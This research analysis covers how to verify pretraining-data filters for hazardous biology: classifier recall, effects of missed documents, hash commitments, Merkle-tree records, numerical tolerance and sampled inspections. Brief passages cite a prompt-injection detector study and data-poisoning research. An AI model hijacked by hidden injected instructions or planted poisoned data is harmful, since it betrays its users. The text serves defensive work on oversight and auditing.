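The way the team made the test documents probably explains much of this. They had no labelled data, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions and used its answers as the harmless documents. For the harmful ones, they asked a version without refusal training to answer questions from WMDP. The test therefore contained only exam answers by a single model, with no scanned papers, forum threads or badly extracted tables, and Claude was sorting its own writing. The team also suggests that written rules may not capture a nuanced definition of harm as well as labelled examples do.

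Chen and colleagues also read samples of the real documents their filter had flagged, and found that these did contain the kind of material they wanted to remove. This is some evidence of the filter's precision on real data but not of its recall, because a sample of flagged documents cannot include any that the filter missed.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) measured this kind of mismatch in another field. It tested a detector for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system that reads it. The detector caught 99.88% of the synthetic attacks but only 86.20% of the original ones, so its miss rate was more than a hundred times higher on the originals. Its overall recall of 94.77% depended on how many attacks of each kind the test set contained. The gap could be smaller or larger for hazardous biology, but a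 single recall figure for a mixed test set would still depend on the mix. An agreement that relied on one would need to state where the test documents came from.

F1 is also unreliable for comparing filters of different types. Rathi and Radford trained a document classifier with an F1 of 0.941 on web text and a token classifier with an F1 of 0.894, but the token classifier filtered more effectively. The two scores measure performance on different tasks. Among token classifiers, a higher F1 was associated with more effective filtering.

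### Where a filter is likely to miss

The filter's misses probably cluster in the kinds of text that its makers had few examples of, so a recall figure describes them less well than it would if they were scattered at random.

A filter may miss hazardous text in unusual formats. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained mostly on scientific papers may perform poorly on other kinds of text, and their own filter's false positives suggest that it does. Most of the documents it removed from StackExchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless, and one was about protecting desktop software from reverse engineering. A classifier that flags a programming question as hazardous biology may well also let hazardous biology through, but the team did not read retained documents to check.

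Hazardous text in languages other than English is even harder to filter. The Deep Ignorance classifier was trained only on English text, which the paper suggests may have caused false positives on translation exercises. An English blocklist can still catch some hazardous text in other languages, because gene symbols and the Latin names of organisms look the same in many of them, but it misses ordinary technical phrases once they are translated. The experiment hardly tested filtering in other languages, because its web corpus was almost entirely English. A frontier developer with a multilingual corpus could not assume that recall measured on English text applied to the rest.

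Anthropic's string-matching method scores a document by the density of dangerous names in it, so it can miss a short hazardous passage in a long, otherwise harmless book. The Deep Ignorance classifier avoids that problem by scoring chunks, but it may miss a procedure split across two chunks if neither half looks hazardous by itself.

Knowledge can also be spread over many pages that a reader would pass as harmless, and Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that a good deal of it is. They compared two models of 113 million parameters, one trained without the most medical documents, which held 20% of all tokens, and the other without the 15% of tokens that a classifier had marked as medical. Loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which rises as a model gives those answers lower probability, increased by 1.39 with the document filter and 2.39 with the token filter. The token filter reduced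 medical ability more while removing less text, so the documents that passed the document filter must still have contained useful medical knowledge. Part of the gap may also arise because a model trained with token filtering is not trained to produce medical words.

Shilov and colleagues found that knowledge was less scattered in English Wikipedia. They removed every article that Wikipedia's topic classifier put under biology, 3.7% of the tokens, and trained a model with 254 million parameters on the rest. The filtered model predicted biology text about as well as an unfiltered model would after 5% of the training compute. Removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well lowered that figure only to 4% and badly hurt the model's ability in those subjects. At this size, most of what the model could learn about biology was in articles labelled as biology. However, encyclopedia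 articles have clearer subjects than most web pages, so this is close to the best case for a document filter.

### What missed documents do to a model

Shilov and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew every label in advance. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. To simulate an imperfect filter, they let a chosen share of the Spanish stories through. The model's error on Spanish text fell quickly once even a small share got past the filter.

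This result suggests that small error rates can matter, but the test conditions were severe. Spanish made up more than half of the original corpus, so letting 1% of it through left about 7 million Spanish tokens, over 1% of the remaining text. In the invented corpus, by comparison, hazardous documents make up only 0.1% before any filtering. A language is also a broad skill that almost any sample helps to teach, while a laboratory method may appear in only a few documents.

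In further runs, the team compared ordinary filtering with their own method, selective gradient masking, while varying recall and the false-positive rate across their full ranges. At most settings with imperfect recall, their method removed more of the Spanish than filtering did, and its advantage was largest when recall was between 40% and 80%. False positives also harm filtering by leaving less text to train on. The team published only the differences between the two methods, so the results do not give the recall at which filtering itself stops working.

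The masking method reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled as hazardous can change only that part, which the developer deletes at the end of training. Unlabelled hazardous documents also tend to change mainly the reserved part. In one run, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens), but after the deletion the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. On the Wikipedia data, the method reduced computing efficiency on general subjects by about 5%. If the method worked at larger scale, it would greatly reduce the harm from misses. But the developer would have to train on the hazardous documents deliberately, and an inspector would then have to confirm that the reserved part had been deleted from the model, instead of confirming that the documents were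 absent from the data.

Rathi and Radford studied noisier filters at several model sizes. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and they made it worse by flipping a random share of its decisions. With accuracy *a* and flip rate *r*, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

so flipping 5% of the decisions raises the error from 11% to about 15%. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The first increases in error weakened the filter most, and further increases made less and less difference. An improvement to a filter that is already good may therefore be worth more than the same improvement to a poor one.

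Random flips are milder than real errors in one respect, because they let through a little of every medical subject, while a filter that doesn't work on Portuguese may let through everything written in it.

Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold. Even when the filter removes nearly all the medical text and much harmless text, enough remains for a large model to learn other subjects. However, the model performed worse across the board, which a commercial developer would notice. Better labels would improve the filter with less loss of performance, but they may become harder to get. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to produce its labels.

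Filtering worked better on their larger models, but they also caution that it could become less effective again at greater scale, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Does the number of misses matter, or their share?

A filter with recall R misses N × p × (1 − R) hazardous documents in a corpus of N documents, where p is the fraction that are hazardous. If a developer makes the corpus ten times larger and changes nothing else, the filter misses ten times as many documents, but their share of the training data stays the same. If what the model learns depends on that share, the old filter is still good enough. If it depends on the number of missed documents, a filter with 90% recall would have to reach 99% to keep the danger constant.

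The best evidence that a text's share of the training data matters comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies of hundreds of thousands of people, mixed them into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. Below a critical share, the models learned almost nothing from the biographies. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost no details when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and its recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training did not help. At a 20% share, the model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

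Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall error more by storing common patterns from the web than by storing facts about people who rarely come up. Storing the biographies becomes worthwhile only when they are frequent enough or the model is large enough. If this explanation is right, a filter could miss many documents and still work, as long as the missed documents stayed below the critical share.

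This is not very reassuring for frontier models, because the critical share falls as models grow, following a power law. The experiment also gave models very many unrelated facts to store. When Gu and colleagues kept only a random subset of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, the models memorised more biographies in total. A model may therefore learn less from 40,000 missed documents on 40,000 different subjects than from a few thousand that all repeat the same method.

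Studies that count exposures to single facts suggest that the number of exposures matters. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted documents about fictional facts into the training data of models with 360 million parameters, and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. If that held for hazardous facts, cutting a fact's appearances from 1,000 to 100 would reduce what the model learned by about as much as cutting them from 100 to 10. A filter with 90% recall would make one such tenfold cut, and a filter with 99% recall would make two. Widely repeated facts would survive filtering best. Some rare facts could survive too, since *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters learned some facts from the rarest group, those with a frequency of 1 to 10.

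Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour, also suggests that the number of missed documents matters more than their share of the data. Shilov and colleagues cite work by Souly and others in which the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. They conclude that larger models need increasingly accurate filters. But attackers design poisoned documents to have as much effect as possible, so the finding may not apply to journal articles that a filter misses.

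None of these experiments used hazardous biology or a frontier model. Together they suggest that the share matters most when a model is short of capacity, and the number of times a fact appears matters more as capacity grows. For a large model, limiting the number of missed documents would be safer than limiting only their share. An agreement would also need a separate limit for annealing. In Deep Ignorance, the annealing mixture was a tenth the size of the pretraining corpus, so a missed document made up ten times as large a share of the mixture.

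### The LAION-5B audit

For some material, even a minute share is unacceptable. LAION-5B was a public dataset of more than five billion captioned image links, which developers used to train image generators. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, had used automated classifiers to look for explicit images and child sexual abuse material. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset still contained 3,226 entries suspected of being child sexual abuse material, or fewer than one in a million, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

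Thiel compared images with child-protection organisations' databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, then searched the dataset for similar images. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working and the databases are incomplete. He also used LAION's own "unsafe" scores to decide where to look, so his audit was likely to miss images that those scores had missed.

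LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from its partner organisations. The removal could not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on the images.

Thiel's audit was possible because the dataset was public and others had spent years cataloguing the illegal images. An auditor of a biosecurity filter would have no comparable catalogue of hazardous text, and publishing one would be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data as a precaution. Frontier developers generally keep their whole corpus private, so an outsider could attempt a similar search only with the developer's permission.

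## Fixing the exact version of the filter

Recall and precision figures apply to only one version of a filter. If a developer changes the threshold or the program that turns web pages into plain text, the old figures no longer apply, even though the filter keeps its name. An agreement that names only a classifier therefore leaves unspecified much of what determines which documents the model learns from.

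### One classifier, several filters

The Deep Ignorance release shows how much can change. O'Brien and colleagues applied the same blocklist to the 89 million annealing documents in three ways, two of them with the same classifier:

| Filter on the annealing data | Share removed | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | about 8.3 million |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | about 4.4 million |
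| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | about 1.8 million |

Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 kept another 2.6 million documents. A developer that declared only that it had used the Deep Ignorance classifier would be telling the truth at either threshold. Many of the extra documents are probably harmless, since the team chose to remove too much rather than too little, but a developer that raised the threshold would still not be using the filter the other parties had agreed to.

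Labels such as "weak" are also inexact. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, O'Brien and colleagues list the paper's weakly filtered model as strongly filtered in pretraining and weakly filtered in annealing. They use "weak filter" in the name of a different model, whose data went through both filtering stages throughout training. The paper also words the escalation rule ambiguously. O'Brien and colleagues specify "two or more" terms in their blog post, but an agreement should state the threshold itself so that an inspector doesn't have to look for it there.

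### The parts that change the outcome

An agreement would have to fix at least these parts:

| Part | How a change alters the outcome |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Retraining gives documents new scores |
| Tokenizer (the rule for cutting text into tokens) | The classifier receives different input, and chunks end in different places |
| Text extraction | Tables or footnotes may disappear before scoring |
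| Chunking | The classifier scores different passages together |
| Blocklist | New terms, or new rules for matching capitals and Greek letters, flag different documents |
| Escalation rule | "Two or more terms" sends more documents to the classifier than "more than two" |
| Threshold | The same scores lead to different decisions |
| Exempted sources | Whole collections skip the filter |
| Order of filtering and deduplication | The filter may score a different copy of a repeated text |
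| Training stages covered | Annealing data may go unscreened |
| Software and number format | Scores shift slightly |

Text extraction is easy to overlook because it happens before the filter runs. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) processed the same web pages with three common extraction programs, then ran the same filtering and deduplication steps on each result. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, 61% survived with only one. A hazard filter that removes a few percent of documents may be less sensitive to the choice of program, because those steps select pages for quality and keep only a small share. But extraction can still have a large effect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a filter that rejects unpredictable text on machine-generated junk pages designed to trap web crawlers. The filter passed 68.1% of one set when the formatting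 tags were left in, because the tags made the gibberish look predictable, but only 1.2% after extraction.

Li and colleagues also found that one of their three programs, jusText, generally drops tables. If a developer scored jusText's output but trained on another program's, the model could learn from a table of reagents and quantities that the classifier never processed. The agreement should therefore require the developer to score exactly the text it trains on.

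Deduplication, which removes near-copies of the same text, can also change which documents remain, depending on whether it happens before or after filtering. Suppose two copies of an article score 0.012 and 0.009 because one includes an extra paragraph, and the filter removes anything above 0.0105. If the developer filters first, it removes the higher-scoring copy and keeps the other. If it deduplicates first, it keeps one copy, perhaps arbitrarily, and the article stays in the data only if that copy scored 0.009. An agreement could avoid this problem by requiring the developer to remove every near-copy of a flagged document.

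The choice of which training stages to filter matters because annealing data often has a higher share of scientific text than pretraining data. In Deep Ignorance, academic papers supplied about 23% of the annealing tokens, while the pretraining corpus came entirely from the web. A filter applied only to pretraining would miss the data where specialised biology is most concentrated.

### Committing to the files

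A hash commitment lets a developer fix all these parts before screening starts without showing them to anyone yet. It works as follows:

1. The developer gathers the classifier weights, tokenizer, blocklist and code, and writes the remaining choices, such as the threshold and the exempted sources, into a settings file.
2. It runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one character of the file produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.
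3. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, adds a long random string, and hashes the manifest.
4. It deposits this final hash, which is only 64 characters long, with the inspector.
5. At the inspection, it hands over the files, the manifest and the random string. The inspector recomputes the hashes, and any mismatch means that something has changed.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, an outsider who knew everything in the manifest except a threshold with four decimal places could hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matched. The inspector must also accept only one commitment for each training run, or a developer could deposit several and later open whichever was most convenient.

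Software companies already use a similar method to protect models from tampering. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and the recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature (*Sentry*, 2025). A specification from the Open Source Security Foundation applies this to all the files in a model's directory. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but the signatures must still be checked manually when a model is downloaded for use. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) extend hashing and signing to the datasets and results of a training run. They argue that without such evidence or outside oversight, the documentation that developers publish with their models consists only of "self-declared statements".

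A matching hash proves that the developer had settled on these files by the deposit date, but not that it ran them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied a similar gap in published language models. Developers sign the original weights, but many people run a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular collections of compressed models and found none that recorded the compiler and processor settings used to make the files. They tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections, and only one came out identical when they used the published information alone, compared with seven when they supplied two missing settings.

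A developer might compress a classifier to save computing time. The commitment should then cover the compressed file that the developer will run and the settings used to compress it.

The commitment also has to cover the classifier's weights, because instructions for training it would not be enough. Liu and Tsai used the same text and software release to recompute one model's calibration file, a set of statistics that guides compression. None of its 186 entries exactly matched the published ones. Training a classifier involves far more arithmetic, so two parties following the same instructions would probably get slightly different classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues published their training settings, including the random seed, but their Hugging Face collection lists neither the classifier nor the blocklist, though it includes the unfiltered data and the trained models. An agreement that adopted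 their filter would need both missing files.

A matching hash is not evidence that the filter is good. If a developer deleted half the blocklist before committing to the hashes, every hash would still match at the inspection.

### When the same files give different scores

An inspector who runs the committed classifier on the same document may get a slightly different score from the developer's. Computers round the result of nearly every operation on decimal numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. As *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains, different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so a program that gives the same result every time on one machine may give a different result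 on another.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such differences in language models on four types of chip. They ran each test prompt 50 times, each time alongside different prompts, and recorded the probabilities the models gave to possible next words. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

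The reason lies in how a model turns its raw output into a probability. For a classifier with two outcomes, the raw output *z* and the score *p* are related by

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A small change in the raw output *z* changes the score *p* by about p(1 − p) times as much. Fu and colleagues found that rounding changes raw outputs by about the same amount across their range, so it moves a score of 0.5 about 24 times as far as a score of 0.0105.

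That does not make a threshold of 0.0105 more reliable, because scores near 0 are also packed more closely together, so just as many documents may cross the threshold. An agreement should therefore define its tolerance in *z*. A band of ±0.001 in the score corresponds to ±0.004 in *z* at a threshold of 0.5, but to nearly ±0.1 at 0.0105, where it would allow much larger discrepancies.

The parties could set the width of the band by running the classifier on the permitted types of chip and measuring how far the results differ. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, did this for several models, including BERT-large, an older relative of the Deep Ignorance classifier. With 32-bit numbers, the results of each operation typically differed by a millionth to a hundred-thousandth, and the differences did not build up steadily through the model. They set their limits at three times the largest differences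 they had observed. In tests on 1,000 inputs per model, no honest run exceeded these limits. Fu and colleagues used a coarser 16-bit format, so the agreement should also specify the number format.

The Deep Ignorance figures allow a rough estimate of how many documents such a band would affect. About 2.6 million annealing documents scored between the thresholds 0.0105 and 0.5, which are about 4.5 units of *z* apart, for an average of about 580,000 documents per unit. If those documents were spread evenly, a band of ±0.001 in *z* would contain about 1,200 of them. The number near 0.0105 is probably higher, because harmless documents tend to cluster at low scores. Even so, rounding could hardly explain a change as large as the one caused by moving the threshold.

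A dishonest developer could still keep every document inside the band and blame rounding. To prevent this, the agreement could require the developer to remove every document that scores above *t* − *d*, where *t* is the agreed threshold and *d* is the most that two honest runs can differ. Any document that the inspector scores above *t* must then have scored above *t* − *d* for the developer, so the developer should have removed it. The developer loses a few more harmless documents, but the inspector can apply a strict rule that no retained document may score above *t*.

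The parties could also try to eliminate the differences. Willison (2025) quotes research from the company Thinking Machines that attributes most of the variation in online AI services to changing demand, which alters how many requests a server processes together. A developer screening a fixed corpus can avoid this by always grouping the documents the same way. *DiFR* (2025) notes that, with suitable software, a verifier using the same model, program and device can demand identical results. But *EigenAI* (2026) finds that this requires everyone to use the same chip architecture, and an inspector may not have the developer's chips several years later. *Verde* (2025) addresses this problem by rewriting operations so that they do arithmetic in the same order on different hardware.

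A tolerance band for the classifier is probably easier to negotiate than identical hardware. The blocklist needs no tolerance, because matching words involves no rounding. In Deep Ignorance, the blocklist alone cleared more than 90% of pretraining documents, and an inspector could require exact agreement on all of them.

### Updating a filter without weakening it

A blocklist frozen in 2018 would not include the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. New laboratory methods bring new terms, and language models now write some of the web's text in styles that an older classifier may not have been trained on. A filter that never changes will therefore probably miss more hazardous text over time. But a developer who can change the filter at will can also weaken it gradually, giving a plausible technical reason for each change.

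Developers could safely make some changes to the filter before reporting them. Adding terms to the blocklist can only send more documents to the classifier, and lowering the classifier's threshold can only remove more documents. Retraining the classifier is riskier, because a version with better overall recall may still pass documents that the old one removed. The parties could require the developer to run both versions and remove whatever either one flags, though more harmless documents would be lost with each new version.

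Another option is to revise the filter on a schedule, for instance once a year. Everyone would know which version applied on a given date, and a developer could not keep proposing small changes until one was accepted. But a dangerous method published just after a revision could get through the filter for a year unless developers were free to add terms in the meantime. The schedule would also need a rule for training runs that overlap a revision, and the simplest is to apply the version in force when screening begins.

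A fixed set of test documents would allow faster updates, since a new version of the filter could replace the old one as soon as it caught at least as much hazardous text. The larger of the two Deep Ignorance test sets is a possible model. O'Brien and colleagues kept all the rewritten versions of a paper in the same part of their data, so that the classifier could not train on one version and be tested on another. An inspector would have to keep such a set secret and limit the number of attempts, or developers could tune their classifiers to it. Each kind of text should also have its own pass mark, because an improvement on journal articles could otherwise hide a decline on forum posts. The test would become outdated along with the filter, so the inspector would need to keep adding documents.

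The parties could also run each new version of the filter on a public reference corpus, such as the unfiltered Deep Ignorance data, and publish the share it removes. A fall from 4.96% to 2.02% would be obvious, but experts would have to read some of the documents the new version no longer removes to tell whether the filter had become weaker or more precise.

None of this removes hazardous documents that an earlier version let into the developer's stored data, so the developer has to screen that data again. O'Brien and colleagues' full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or some 2,900 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one of their models. Yet by their count, even their most compute-intensive filter needed less than 1% as many arithmetic operations as training, including those used to build the filter. The chips may therefore have been idle for much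 of the filtering run, and a better-organised run could take far fewer chip-hours.

Not every update would require rerunning the whole filter. If the developer had stored the classifier's scores, it could apply a new threshold without recomputing them. If an update only added blocklist terms, the developer would need to score only the documents that the new terms escalated. Requiring the developer to screen the data again before each new training run therefore seems reasonable. This requirement would not cover models that the developer had already trained on the old data, so the agreement would have to state whether an update created any duties for those models.

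### Who trains the classifier, and who may see it

A developer has the computing power and varied text needed to train a good classifier, but it also has an incentive to keep useful biology in its data. A government may know more about which information is dangerous but may be unwilling to put that knowledge into a file that companies hold. A classifier trained by an independent body and shared by all developers would be easier to inspect, but any kind of text it missed would reach every model.

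Publishing the classifier would let outside researchers test it on languages and formats its makers had neglected. They could also show which harmless documents it removed, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the article on a basketball tournament. But anyone could then find out what passes the filter and use its scores to search public text for the most hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues say they could be fairly open because their filter targets only a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The makers of a filter for truly dangerous material would have to be more careful.

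Keeping the classifier secret offers little protection against the developer, which has to run it on the whole corpus and so will learn what passes even if it never sees the weights. Secrecy mainly hinders outsiders, such as people who want to plant hazardous text online or find it there. The parties could therefore publish the rules, the threshold and the hash, and let approved researchers submit documents for scoring. WMDP-Bio is a precedent for controlled access, since its collection of hazardous papers is available only to registered users.

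A party that trains a classifier may be able to hide exceptions in it, and a matching hash would not reveal them. Two parties with opposing interests could each train a classifier, and the developer could remove every document that either classifier flagged. An exception would then work only if both classifiers contained it. However, the developer would lose more harmless text, and the inspector would have to check two sets of files.

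## Checking that the filter ran on the whole corpus and was obeyed

A hash commitment fixes which filter the developer promised to run. To confirm that the developer ran it on the whole corpus and acted on the results, an inspector needs records of which documents came in, how each scored and where it went. The developer has to make these records while it prepares the data, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later.

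### Records for every document

The developer would keep four things:

- an incoming list, made at ingestion, with a number, a source and a hash for every document
- a result for each document: how many blocklist terms it contains, its classifier score if it has one, and the decision
- the retained set
- the discarded set

With a two-stage filter, most documents never get a classifier score, so a missing score could mean either that the document passed the blocklist or that the classifier crashed on it. The developer should therefore record the number of blocklist terms in every document, and the agreement should treat it as a violation if a document has enough terms to require a score but doesn't have one.

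Keeping the discarded set is risky because it gathers the most hazardous text in the corpus in one place. A developer might reasonably want to delete it, but an inspector would then have only hashes of the removed documents and could not judge whether the filter had removed the right ones. Encrypting the set and storing it until the inspection ends would be a sensible compromise.

### One fingerprint for millions of documents

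The developer could hash the whole incoming list as one file, but the inspector would then need the entire list to check a single entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer builds it as follows:

1. It hashes each document's record.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains.
4. It deposits the root with the inspector.

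Changing any record changes the root. To prove that a document is on the list, the developer supplies its record and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, and the inspector recomputes the hashes up to the root. The 409,935,485 pretraining documents in Deep Ignorance would need 29 levels, so the proof for any one document would be less than a kilobyte.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of tampering with audio training data, proposes a tree of this kind in which each entry covers a sample's identifier, label and files. The developer can publish the root in an append-only log, which people can add to but not edit. The training program stops if the data it is about to load does not match the root.

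For a hazard filter, the developer would deposit one root for the list of incoming documents before screening starts and another for the results afterwards. If it could fix the list after seeing the scores, it could leave off the flagged documents that it wanted to keep in the training data.

Shen and colleagues point out that hashes match only exact copies. If the developer strips page headers after filtering, none of the altered documents will match its record. Requiring the developer to train on exactly the text it scored would prevent this. Without that requirement, the developer must record both versions and the program that turned one into the other.

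### Reconciling the lists

Every incoming document should end up in exactly one place:

incoming = retained + discarded

The totals in the invented corpus balance in this way, but they would still balance if someone put a flagged journal article back and moved a harmless web page to the discarded set in its place. The inspector therefore has to match the sets document by document. A list of 410 million hashes takes up about 13 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer can sort and compare lists of that size.

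Real pipelines also remove duplicates and low-quality pages, so the record of discarded documents should give a reason for each removal. For a document removed as a duplicate, the record should identify the copy that was kept, and that copy should have its own score.

Reconciliation would catch a script that puts rejected documents back, as long as the developer's records of the original decisions are honest. But it can't catch false scores, so a developer that wanted to keep a licensed journal collection could record a score of zero for every article and the lists would still balance.

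### Running the filter again

The simplest strong check is to rerun the agreed filter on the retained set and look for documents that score above the threshold, allowing for the tolerance band. If the inspector finds one, the developer either never scored it, recorded a false score, or put it back after the filter rejected it. This check does not require the inspector to trust the developer's logs.

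Rerunning the filter takes little computing compared with training the model. O'Brien and colleagues report that their two-stage filter used 6.92 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations on the pretraining data and 7.77 × 10¹⁸ on the annealing data. The total, about 7.7 × 10¹⁹, is roughly a quarter of one percent of the 3.14 × 10²² operations used to train the model. They give a higher figure, 0.83%, because they include building the filter, which an inspector would not have to repeat.

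The repeat can take even less compute if it covers only the retained set. In the annealing data, the blocklist sent 9.36% of documents to the classifier, which rejected a little over half of them, so an inspector would need to score only the rest, 4.4% of the total. If the developer used the blocklist alone, the repeat needs only a text search, and no retained document should contain enough listed terms to trigger removal.

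These operation counts understate the machine time because the original filtering run used its chips inefficiently. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the run's 2,900 chip-hours would still cost less than $9,000. Screening a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 27 times as large, would cost about $240,000 at the same efficiency.

How the ratio changes for other models depends mainly on the relative sizes of the classifier and the model. If the classifier has *p* parameters and reads *T* tokens, and the model has *P* parameters and trains on *D* tokens, then

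filtering cost / training cost ≈ 2pT / 8.32PD

A classifier needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. Training usually needs about six, but O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32, mainly because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. With the same filter and data, a model ten times larger would lower the ratio of filtering compute to training compute to about 0.025%. A larger corpus alone wouldn't change the ratio, because filtering and training compute would both grow in proportion.

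Filtering takes more compute relative to training when the classifier is larger or reads more documents. If the Deep Ignorance classifier had read every document instead of only those the blocklist flagged, filtering would have used up to 3% as much compute as training. A classifier as large as the model being trained would use about 24% as much to read everything once. If an agreement used a frontier model as its filter, inspection would therefore also take a lot of compute.

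For a small classifier, the harder problem is getting access to the data.

### When the inspector can repeat only part of the run

Suppose that the developer splits its corpus into equal batches, or shards, and lets the inspector pick some at random. If a fraction *f* of the shards went unscreened, each pick has a probability of 1 − f of missing them. The chance that *k* picks include at least one unscreened shard is

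1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of shards went unscreened, an inspector who picks 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one of them. If 0.1% went unscreened, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need about 3,000 picks to reach 95%. An unscreened shard is easy to recognise. The Deep Ignorance filter removed 5% of annealing documents, so an unscreened shard of 100,000 similar documents would contain thousands that the filter would have removed.

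The chance of detection in the formula depends on the number of affected shards, not the number of affected documents, so a developer is less likely to be caught if the violations are concentrated in a few shards. Suppose a corpus of 400 million documents is divided by source into 4,000 shards, and someone puts back 40,000 flagged articles, all from one journal collection in one shard. The inspector would find them only by picking that shard, and would have a 7.5% chance of picking it in a sample of 300.

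Shuffling the documents before dividing them into shards solves much of this problem. After the developer deposits the root, the inspector chooses a random number, and a public rule combines it with each document's hash to assign the document to a shard. This spreads the 40,000 articles across the corpus, about ten to a shard, so checking almost any shard would reveal some of them.

| Violation | Chance of detection, shards sorted by source | Chance of detection, documents shuffled |
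|---|---|---|
| 40 whole shards unscreened | 96% | almost certain |
| 40,000 articles put back, all in one source shard | 7.5% | almost certain |
| 40 articles put back, all in one source shard | 7.5% | 96% |
| 4 articles put back, all in one source shard | 7.5% | 27% |

The table assumes 300 different shards out of 4,000. Four articles might not affect what the model learns, unless they were chosen for being unusually useful. If so few matter under the agreement, the inspector has to repeat the whole run.

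The inspector must also choose the shards after the developer has deposited the root. If a formula derived the choice from the root, a developer with 1% of its shards unscreened could change a meaningless detail in the list, recompute the root and see which shards were selected. It would need about 20 attempts to get a selection that missed every bad shard. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) addresses the same problem in a system for proving that an online service ran the advertised model. The provider's own commitment determines which parts of the computation it must prove, so Song assumes that a cheating provider can make 2⁶⁴ attempts. It then takes 105 samples to give a provider that cheats on half of the computation only a one-in-a-trillion chance of escaping detection. If the provider had only one attempt, 40 samples would be enough.

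### Keeping the data with the developer

An inspector could check the run without taking the corpus away by repeating it in a secured facility, relying on hardware that signs a statement of what it executed, or accepting a mathematical proof.

In a secured facility, the inspector brings the committed filter to the data and leaves with only the totals and the numbers of any offending documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare such arrangements to the "clean rooms" used in mergers, where a few people may examine confidential files under strict rules. They also want the facility to prevent the audited company from observing or influencing the tests. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried a technical version with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in production.

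This method adds almost no computation. However, the developer may own the machines and could make them falsely report that nothing scored above the threshold. The inspector could bring its own computer, or recompute the scores of a random sample of documents on a separate one. The committed root prevents the developer from swapping in a cleaner copy of the retained set for the visit.

Signed execution relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a chip that runs a program isolated from the rest of the computer. The enclave hashes the program and its input, runs the program, and signs the hashes and the result with a key that is meant never to leave the chip. An inspector who recognises the hashes of the filter and the retained set can then accept the result without seeing the documents.

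Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built such a system for statements about datasets, such as the proportion of women in them. Hashing and signing made the same work inside an enclave take 0.36% to 2.05% longer. But the datasets were only 2 and 100 megabytes. Hashing the larger one took 1.1 seconds. At that rate, hashing 2 terabytes, roughly the size of the Deep Ignorance pretraining text, would take about six hours, or less with several machines.

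Running a language model in an enclave can be much slower and more expensive. *Attestable Audits* (2025) tested a compressed model with 8 billion parameters inside enclaves on ordinary processors, which cost 21.7 times as much as running a model on a graphics chip and was 100 times slower. Newer chips such as the H100 have their own enclave features, and Duddu and colleagues cite work that found comparable performance on them.

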